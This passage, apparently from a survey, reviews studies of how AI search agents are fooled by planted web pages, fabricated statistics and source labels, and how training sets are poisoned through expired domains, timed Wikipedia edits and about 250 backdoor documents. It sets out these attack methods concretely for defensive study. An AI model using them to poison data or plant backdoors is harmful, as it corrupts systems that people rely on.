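| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 29.7% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
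| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 26.6% | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 28.6% | 36.2% | 38.8% |

Without the additional instructions, the average rises from 43% for a bare assertion to 51% for fabricated corroboration, but only three of the ten models show a steady rise. Each percentage appears to be based on about 60 answers, so any one of them could be off by about 12 points. The most striking result may be in the first column, where a bare assertion by an unknown poster was enough to get a recommendation from even the most resistant model more than a quarter of the time.

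Fabricated corroboration had a clearer effect on whether the agents noticed a problem. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded each run from 0 to 2 on how well the agent recognised evidence as unverifiable or not really independent. The average fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for claims with fabricated corroboration. Recommendations rose much less than recognition fell, perhaps because an agent that notices nothing wrong can still leave a brand out, for instance if it prefers a well-known one.

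The copying calculation used on the online bookshops would help little here, because the agent has only a few pages about a brand that no other pages mention.

### Appearance, relevance and accuracy

A page that backs up a false claim with certificates looks more trustworthy but also contains more false statements, so it is hard to tell which of the two an agent responds to. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) separated appearance from accuracy by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for every search. The researchers could keep a document's facts correct while making it look untrustworthy, with the address of a known fake-news site and a matching style. They could also make it irrelevant, or make it look respectable and fill it with errors.

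The study tested 12 systems on 400 questions. Six were versions of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano with different amounts of reasoning, and the rest were small open models trained to search. The table shows averages across all 12. "No answer" includes runs in which a system replied that it didn't know, used up its 100 searches or didn't give its answer in the required form.

| Documents | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
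|---|---|---|---|
| Good in all three respects | 65.8% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| All untrustworthy in appearance | 56.8% | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| All irrelevant | 17.7% | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| All factually wrong | 17.1% | 49.4% | 33.5% |

The systems responded least to appearance. Search-R1, one of the open models, got 80% of its answers right with respectable-looking documents and 79% with disreputable-looking ones. GPT-5-mini did respond when it had the most time to reason. When the documents looked disreputable, it kept looking for something better and used up its searches in 63% of runs, compared with 32% when they looked respectable.

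Ignoring appearance did no harm in this test because every disreputable document was correct. The results therefore don't show how many errors an agent could avoid by paying attention to appearance, but they do show that most of these systems would have little protection against a false page from an obviously bad site.

Irrelevant and false documents reduced correct answers by about the same amount, but false documents led to many more wrong answers. A false page seems to answer the agent's question, so the agent has less reason to keep looking or give up than when it can see that a page is about something else.

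Most of the correct answers that remained came from memory. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia. When GPT-5-mini at medium effort had only false documents, it still got 60% of these right, compared with 66% when it had no search tool. On the other half, which is too recent for the models to know, correct answers fell to almost zero. An agent that does well on familiar facts may have no defence against false documents when it researches something new, which is when people are most likely to use an agent.

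When only about half of the documents were false, the systems still got 48% of the answers right on average. The false documents disagreed with one another, while the correct ones all drew on the same evidence, so an agent that searched several times could look for the answer that recurred. As with RA-RAG, this would fail if the false documents agreed.

### Anchoring sub-questions to the original question

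Pan and colleagues wanted to know how much of a report planted documents can take over, so they scored all of its claims instead of recording whether one false claim appeared. They took 30 claims from each report and had a model judge which of them matched the planted documents:

$$\text{infection score}=\frac{\text{total weight of the matching claims}}{\text{total weight of all 30 claims}}$$

A plain fact has a weight of 4, a recommendation 5, an evaluation 6, a claim about causes 7, and a claim that frames the whole topic 8. If a report has 20 facts and 10 framing claims, the total weight is 160. If five of the framing claims are infected, the score is 40/160, or 25%, although they make up 17% of the claims. The researchers chose the weights, but other weightings led to the same conclusions.

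The average score over 25 questions was 26.4% when five planted documents per question could appear alongside real search results. To test whether the damage came from the sub-questions or from the number of planted documents the agent read, the researchers kept the sub-questions fixed from runs with one or five planted documents. They then varied how many planted documents could appear in the results of later searches.

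| Infection score | One planted document in later searches | Five planted documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions from a run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Sub-questions from a run with five | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first set of sub-questions, planting five documents instead of one made no difference, because the agent rarely searched for their subject. With the second set, even one document did more damage than five did with the first. The bottom-right cell repeats the conditions of the main test, which gave 26.4%, so differences of about three points may be noise. The gap between the two rows is much larger.

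More rounds of research did not reduce the planted story's influence. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% however many rounds the agent ran, but the false material became harder to spot. After two rounds, one report on solar cells included a claim that perovskite technology, a leading candidate for next-generation panels, had collapsed. After more rounds, the claim was that perovskite panels had lost over 40% of their efficiency within eight months in desert tests. A reader who would question the first claim as opinion might accept the second because it looks like a measurement.

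As a defence, Pan and colleagues propose storing the user's original question and showing it to the model again whenever it draws findings from a page or writes new sub-questions. In the fusion example, this cut the share of sub-questions that followed the planted story from 77% to 32%. They compared this defence with three others on ten questions.

| Defence | Infection score | Report quality (0 to 1) |
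|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Filtering out high-perplexity text | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Rewording the question | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Anchoring to the original question | 18.3% | 0.617 |

Anchoring requires only a longer prompt at each step, without retraining or a separate checking program. It also improved the quality score, which the researchers attribute to reports staying closer to the question. It lowered the infection score on two other agents, from 7.5% to 4.0% and from 15.9% to 6.6%, but results varied so much between questions that these averages are uncertain. The perplexity filter did better here than the Cornell Tech results suggest it would. The reason could be that Pan's team planted whole documents instead of adding a passage to real ones, or it could be chance, since there were only ten questions.

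Anchoring does not remove planted documents from the search results, so they can still affect the sub-questions that remain. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can get around it with documents that closely match the original question. Anchoring also cannot help when the question contains the false premise. If someone asks what causes bixonimania, every well-anchored sub-question will be about bixonimania. An agent that stays close to the question may also miss an unexpected but genuine lead, and a quality score based on the original question would hardly reflect the omission.

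### Telling the agent to be careful

In the cautious instructions they tested, Bi and colleagues told agents to be wary of unfamiliar brands and promotional material, check important claims against authoritative or independent sources, watch for sources that only seem independent, and express uncertainty where the evidence stayed weak. To follow these instructions, an agent has to keep track of which claims it could confirm.

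On average, the instructions reduced recommendations of invented brands from about 47% to 35%. They roughly halved the rate for Kimi K3 but barely changed it for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model made three more searches and page visits per question. Across the ten models, the instructions added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits and about a quarter more text to process. All ten models gave slightly less useful answers, by up to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

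Explicit reasoning before each step also helped. When Bi and colleagues turned it on in two models, the models recommended invented brands 9 to 20 percentage points less often, with or without the cautious instructions.

Many agents were still fooled despite the instructions, partly because few of them did a proper check. The researchers counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that was not one of the planted ones. Agents did this in about 2% of runs without the instructions and 17% with them. The rate was the same for all three versions of the false claim, so agents checked corroborated claims as often as uncorroborated ones.

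The paper's abstract says that this checking rarely led an agent to correct itself, but the detailed results suggest that agents seldom go back to something they have already accepted, and that a check usually works when they do. An agent visibly accepted an invented brand and then checked it properly in only 23 of the runs with cautious instructions, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those. These numbers are too small to show whether corroboration made correction less likely.

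### Fact-checking what the agent retrieves

If agents seldom check on their own initiative, developers could make checking a fixed step, as Michael Schlichtkrull proposed in *Attacks by Content* (2025). Much work on agent security concerns hidden instructions in web pages, such as a line telling the agent to send someone a password. Schlichtkrull pointed out that false or one-sided information can change what an agent does even without such instructions, and that a filter for hidden commands will not catch false information. He proposed that agents use automated fact-checking on what they retrieve, looking for outside evidence on a claim and judging how far to trust its source.

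A typical fact-checking program splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. For a page about an invented brand, "insufficient" is the most useful verdict because no genuine page contradicts the claim, as with bixonimania before the hoax became known. An agent that drops only refuted claims would keep it.

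The main drawback of fact-checking is the number of additional searches. Zhang and colleagues estimated the work added by a simpler step, in which a model looks once at each retrieved text and judges whether someone has manipulated it. The number of model calls would rise by 7% to 11% if the agent screened only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it screened everything. Fact-checking would take far more work. STORM retrieves about 28 pages per question. If each page had five claims worth checking and each claim took two searches, the agent would need about 280 additional searches per question. To keep that number manageable, it would have to check only the claims that its report depends on.

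A fact-checker that uses the same search engine as the agent can find the same planted pages. Forgers fabricate corroboration so that a checker looking for a second source will find one. A check is more reliable if it uses records that the forger cannot write to. For example, before recommending an unknown sunscreen, an agent could look for it in an official register of approved products. Restaurants and software usually have no such register, so the agent can only report that it found no independent evidence.

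## Fabricated statistics that models detect but still believe

In the planted-page tests, agents noticed fewer problems when a false claim came with invented certificates and test reports. Either the models could not recognise bad evidence, or they could but did not check for it. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tried to find out which in *Trust, but Don't Verify* by showing models impossible statistics, both alone and in the middle of a discussion.

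### An analyst who disagrees with everyone

Pradhan and Goley, of Amazon, wrote workplace message threads in which four sources estimate the same number. In one thread, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a company called Aurex keeps. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report has 82%, and one of Aurex's customers passes on a figure of 80%. The team's analyst says 49%. The partner then asks the model for its best estimate. Two other threads have the same structure but concern the return on an advertising campaign and the spread of a disease in a county.

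The analyst's message comes in several versions.

| Version | What the analyst writes about the 49% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It came from "my churn model". |
| Method only | The model used 18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts, with a standard statistical correction. |
| Method and valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46–52%. |
| Method and impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97–49.03% and a tiny p-value. |
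| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task, with or without a measure of fit. |

The researchers also varied which sources agreed, whether those sources had conflicts of interest and how senior the partner sounded. They ran over a million trials in total on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

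Simple arithmetic shows what is wrong with the narrow interval. If 49% of 2,400 customers stay, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times 0.51}{2400}}\approx 0.0102$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so this one should run from about 47% to 51%, a width of four points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, which is 67 times too narrow. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval that narrow would require a sample of more than ten million customers.

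The other two fabrications are harder to catch. The advertising analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from a test in 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that compares the real split with every alternative cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.00029. But nothing in the message indicates that the analyst used such a test. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97. Pradhan and Goley put the maximum for such data at about 0.75, but they also mention published values of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is implausible but not impossible.

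### The Source Preference Index

To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers used the Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals the average of the other sources, and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. For example, if the other sources average 82, the analyst's figure is 49 and the model's estimate is 55, the index is (55 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.82.

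The index measures influence rather than error, because Aurex doesn't exist and no estimate of its customer retention is correct. Giving the analyst extra weight is reasonable in itself, since the other three sources don't explain how they got their numbers. The test is whether a model gives the analyst less weight when the analyst's numbers are impossible.

### Detected alone, credited in discussion

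When nobody agreed with the analyst, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.45 over a bare claim. Adding impossible statistics to the method raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones, though it should not have raised it at all. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.56, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.52.

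This average combines threads with very different results. The first row below shows how often a model identified the specific flaw when asked to review only that claim. The other rows show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would be an equal share. These shares cover all patterns of agreement, including those in which another source agreed with the analyst. All figures are averages across the six models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

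| | Customer retention | Advertising return | Disease prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw identified alone | 99% | 8% | 78% |
| Influence: bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Influence: method only | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Influence: method and valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Influence: method and impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

The flaw is easiest to see in the retention thread, where impossible statistics had only about 30% of the influence that valid ones added. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave them almost no credit. In the advertising thread, impossible statistics were as influential as valid ones, but the models could rarely identify the flaw there, so they were mostly not ignoring a flaw they could detect.

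The disease thread is the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's argument. Five of the six models identified the implausible correlation at least 75% of the time when they saw it alone. In the discussion, the analyst influenced all six models more when citing that correlation than when citing the valid one.

The comparison with isolated claims is imperfect because the two tests differ in their instructions as well as in the number of sources. For isolated claims, the prompt called the model a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for problems, whereas in the thread the model had to estimate a number. A human analyst asked only for a quick estimate might also miss an odd interval. Under the reviewer prompt, every model also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted only answers that named the right flaw.

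Models might also have been drawn to the precise number without trusting its source. To test this, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requiring an estimate. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of trials when the claim came with impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. The retention thread was again an exception, as Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when it saw only the method, but 52% when it also saw the impossible interval.

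Technical language alone did not persuade most models. Unsuitable methods added little to an analyst's influence, although OLMo still picked the analyst who used them as the most credible source in 78% of trials. The models therefore judged methods fairly accurately, but they seldom checked whether the reported numbers fitted the method.

### Questioning a figure and then using it

Five of the models produce readable reasoning, and another model classified what they wrote there about the analyst. In the retention thread, these five models questioned the impossible statistics in only 12% to 29% of trials. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. This is *detection without discounting*, in which a model notices a flaw but does not give the source less weight.

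In one trial, Opus described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow", then called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it. OLMo flagged a possible error or p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant), but also adopted the figure in full.

In the other two threads, the models questioned the statistics in at most 6% of trials, so they failed to raise the problem far more often than they raised it and carried on. These rates are approximate because the classifying model and a human reader agreed only moderately on what counts as questioning, with the human finding slightly more cases.

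### Asking the model to check

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions. The first told the models to think critically about all sources, and it had almost no effect. The second told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaws in the experiment, which nobody could write without knowing the fabrications in advance. The table gives the index when the analyst worked alone.

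| Model | Impossible: no prompt | Impossible: verify | Impossible: checklist | Valid: no prompt | Valid: verify | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
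| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted false statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That is true, but it leaves out that the prompts also widened the gap between the weight models gave valid statistics and the weight they gave impossible ones. The average gap grew from 0.04 without a prompt to 0.18 with the checklist, and it grew in all six models. GPT-5.4 nearly halved the weight it gave impossible statistics and barely changed the weight it gave valid ones. For Haiku, Qwen and OLMo, the gap grew because the checklist increased their trust in valid statistics more than in impossible ones.

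Checking each source's numbers separately before combining them would be more dependable for an agent that collects its own data. A short program can compare an interval with its sample size, and the rest of the discussion would not affect the result.

### What happens inside the models

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to find out what information they contain. Pradhan and Goley used Qwen and OLMo, training probes on one thread and testing them on the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

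Probes for whether the analyst's method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes for whether the statistics were valid scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models were given the claim alone, the validity probes scored 0.87 and 0.88, so the researchers conclude that the discussion suppresses the signal.

These results don't show that the models lose the information. The scoring for isolated claims counted a consistently backwards probe as a success, so one trained on the disease claims received a perfect score for getting every retention claim the wrong way round. Even in isolation, then, the three subjects had no common signal for "these numbers are wrong". And within the retention thread, a probe could still separate valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo during the discussion, though it may only have recognised the unusual digits.

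*Causal tracing* tests whether a piece of text influences the answer. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's explanation, then restored the original values one layer at a time and measured how far the answer returned to normal. In Qwen, restoring the early layers moved the answer much of the way back to normal, and the pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. When other sources agreed with the analyst, the explanation had almost no effect.

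This is good evidence that the explanation itself drives Qwen's answer, but the researchers made the model answer immediately, so it is little evidence about what happens during longer reasoning. They ran the full analysis only on Qwen and repeated one part of it on OLMo.

Training didn't remove the weakness in OLMo. Across four versions from successive training stages, the gap in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

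The behavioural results also have a narrow scope. Every thread had the same four roles, and each fabrication changed only one or two figures in an otherwise sensible message. An agent on the open web reads longer documents and can search for more evidence. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also behave differently.

### Trust in a name

In this experiment, the models gave much more weight to a source's explanation than to its name. The analyst in these threads has no reputation and relies on persuasive writing. The bank often has a famous name, such as Goldman Sachs, but gives no method. When the statistics were valid, five of the six models still picked the unknown analyst as the most credible source in at least 92% of the retention trials. Mentioning that a source had a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.02 on average.

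Other studies from 2026 keep the content constant and change the name of the source. *AuthorityBench* (2026) defines this kind of trust as a default that depends on the publisher rather than on any single document. Its main measure is PageRank, which *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a paper from Google, had found to be almost unrelated to accuracy.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products with matching content but different source labels. Most of the larger models strongly preferred some sources over others. Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled with a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. In a test with real articles on 3,855 news events, swapping the outlets' names changed which articles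 the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect.

Such preferences can lead agents to choose worse results in live searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and research papers. It compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted cases where the agent chose only one of the two. Agents chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time when it came from a site the model favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

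Results from the two sites could also differ in ways the requirements didn't capture, so Song and colleagues swapped the site labels on equally suitable results. Each model then chose the same product more often under a favoured label, by 19 to 65 percentage points. They also trained three small models to pick the better of two products from invented shops. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. A model can therefore learn to prefer a source because of its good record, then rely on that preference instead of looking at the item.

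Repetition can overturn even a strong preference for a type of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and organisations, in plain tables so that writing style could not matter. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when one social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government's. Repeating the text therefore swayed the models more than adding a second source did, even though only the second source could add independent evidence.

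These results seem to conflict with *DeepStress*, in which most search systems hardly reacted to disreputable-looking pages. The likely reason is that a preference for certain source names matters most when a model can choose between sources, as the models in these studies could. The systems in *DeepStress* received only one document per search.

The effect of a named source can also depend on the wording of the statement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) asked models to rate meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. With the original New Age wording, statements attributed to the spiritual leader were rated higher in ten of twelve comparisons. With physics vocabulary, those attributed to the scientist were rated higher, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell while the scientist's changed little. Since the statements were meaningless,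 the models seem to have judged whether the wording suited the speaker.

A forger can easily copy a persuasive style, but a trusted name is harder to use if the agent checks the actual web address. A trusted site can still carry a false claim, as the medical journal did with bixonimania. Checking the arithmetic would catch the analyst who reports an interval of 48.97–49.03%, but not one who invents the same 49% and correctly calculates the interval as 47–51%.

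## Poisoned training sets: when the page that was checked is not the page that is downloaded

The pages in a training set often change between being checked and being used, unlike a statistic that an agent checks and uses a moment later. The people who assemble the set look at a page when they add it, but others may download it again years later, when it contains something else.

LAION-5B, a public collection for training image models, consists of five billion captioned images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Storing that many images is expensive, and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers of such collections instead publish a list of each image's web address and caption. A team that wants the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever it finds there. The owner of a website can change the picture at any time without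 changing the list, so the team may download a different image from the one that was checked.

### Expired domains

A website's owner leases its domain name and loses it by not renewing. Whoever registers the name next controls what appears at every address under it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the resulting attack *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address. In 2022 they looked up every domain in ten web-scale datasets and calculated what share of the images in each dataset a buyer could have controlled for $1,000.

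| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

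The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the last column than its table does, but the share is well under 1% in both. Even so, $60 a year at 2023 prices would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, and earlier experiments had poisoned models with shares of that size. Older lists have more expired domains, but new lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, the $1,000 budget could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

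To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They answered every request for an image with "not found", so they poisoned nothing. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested on their own computers what a buyer could have achieved. They trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of ten targets. For six of the ten, the model classified an unrelated picture as the object the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a filter for adult content flagged nine of ten harmless pictures.

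The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. One domain in Conceptual Captions 3M had a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every picture. A model trained on that download would have learned from captions paired with advertisements, even though no one meant to poison the data. In LAION-400M, about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed noticeably by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains responsible and saw nothing malicious. With so many innocent changes, an attack would be hard to spot just by looking for changed images.

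### Encyclopedia snapshots

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Anyone can edit it, but its editors undo most vandalism quickly, so a false edit rarely lasts long on the live site. However, Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers download a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. If an article contains a false sentence when it is copied, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live site ten minutes later.

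Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when a Wikipedia article would be copied into the snapshot, because the copying followed a regular order and pace. A vandal could therefore time a false edit to land just before the copy. About 32% of the reversals they studied came more than an hour after the edit. From these two findings, they estimated that well-timed false edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 were higher than the English one.

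The researchers calculated all of these figures from public edit records and never edited Wikipedia themselves. They acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But 6.5% is hundreds of times the 0.01% that worked in earlier experiments, so an attacker who fell far short of it could still have an effect.

### Hashes, delays and what they miss

The researchers proposed one defence for each weakness. For lists of addresses, the maintainer publishes a *cryptographic hash* of every image along with the list. A hash is a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. Changing one pixel changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one.

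By the paper's 2024 revision, six of the ten datasets came with hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, which had made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

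Outsiders can't tell how well commercial models are protected. Major developers keep the origins of their data secret, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from.

Maintainers have a reason to leave the check optional. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Owners had resized, cropped or recompressed many of the others, and a strict check discards them all. *Perceptual hashes* tolerate such small changes because they describe roughly what a picture looks like. But these hashes offer little protection against attackers, who can alter a picture so that its perceptual hash still matches.

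A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the maintainer computes it a year after collecting the address, and the domain changed owners in between, the hash will match the new owner's picture. A page that was false from the start will also pass the check if it hasn't changed. The bixonimania preprints, for example, would have matched their hashes, and if their author had corrected them, a strict check would have rejected the corrected versions.

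An agent that collects its own data can protect itself most simply by keeping the copy it checked and training on that copy, instead of downloading the page again. It then doesn't need a hash to detect a later swap. But it will also miss later corrections and withdrawals, so it would have to look for retractions separately. Doubao had a similar problem when it went on citing the Fudan researchers' articles after the researchers had deleted them.

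Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by giving editors more time to reverse false edits. It could copy its articles in random order over a whole day, so that a vandal would not know when each one would be copied. Vandalism took about 2.5 hours to detect on average, so by the paper's estimate this would protect around 90% of articles from a single false edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during that time. Editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that survives would fall from half to a tenth. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

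The remaining tenth is probably not a random sample. Attackers can choose articles that get little attention, or languages with few editors, where false sentences last longer. They can also write something that looks right to a human editor, and a delay helps only if somebody notices the error before the delay ends.

Neither defence works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a system might accept a caption for an image only if many websites pair the two. This would make an attack harder, but sites that copy each other or coordinate would be a problem, as they are for truth-discovery methods.

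### About 250 documents

If some bad pages will always get in, it matters how many a model can train on without harm. Researchers had usually measured this as a share of the training data. One earlier experiment, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, that would be about 155,000 documents of average length for these experiments. On this view, large models are safer because few people could write enough to fill even a small share of their training sets.

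Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models received proportionally more clean text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is in the prompt. The intended behaviour here was writing gibberish.

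The backdoor never worked with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A plausible explanation is that more clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models need fewer examples to learn from, and the two effects roughly cancel.

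The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a certain phrase was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents an attack needs is a serious problem for filters that aim only to keep the poisoned share small. Suppose a filter guarantees that poisoned text makes up no more than 0.001% of the training set. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, the average in the experiment, this many could remain:

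| Training set | Tokens | Poisoned documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set for the 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 71 |
| Standard set for the 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | about 1,550 |
| FineWeb, a public set of web text | up to 15 trillion | about 89,000 |

The guarantee protects the smallest model, because it allows only 71 planted documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest model, it would allow six times the 250 that succeeded. To get below 100 documents in that model's 260-billion-token training set, the filter would have to be about 15 times stricter, and larger sets would need an even stricter limit. Developers would do better to measure what share of planted documents a filter misses. If a filter catches 99% of them, an attacker has to plant 25,000 for 250 to get through, however large the training set is.

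The last row of the table is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues did not train on anything near 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release. More training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the speed varied in ways the researchers could not explain.

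Souly and colleagues also did not test whether 250 pages can make a model repeat a false claim as fact. A trigger phrase probably appears rarely or never in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with many true pages, as it does in live search, so it might need more copies as the clean text grows. A small fixed number of copies is more likely to be enough for an invented subject such as bixonimania.

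Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. It adds that attackers were limited mostly by the difficulty of getting their pages into a training set, not by how many they needed. Both points are reasonable, but a public list of addresses without hashes removes much of that difficulty, because it shows attackers which pages will be in the set. Defenders who inspect the data also have to find 250 documents among the equivalent of about 155 million.

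### Learning when most of the data is bad

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proved in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a learner can sometimes narrow the answer down to a few candidates even when most of its data is bad and it cannot tell which items are bad.

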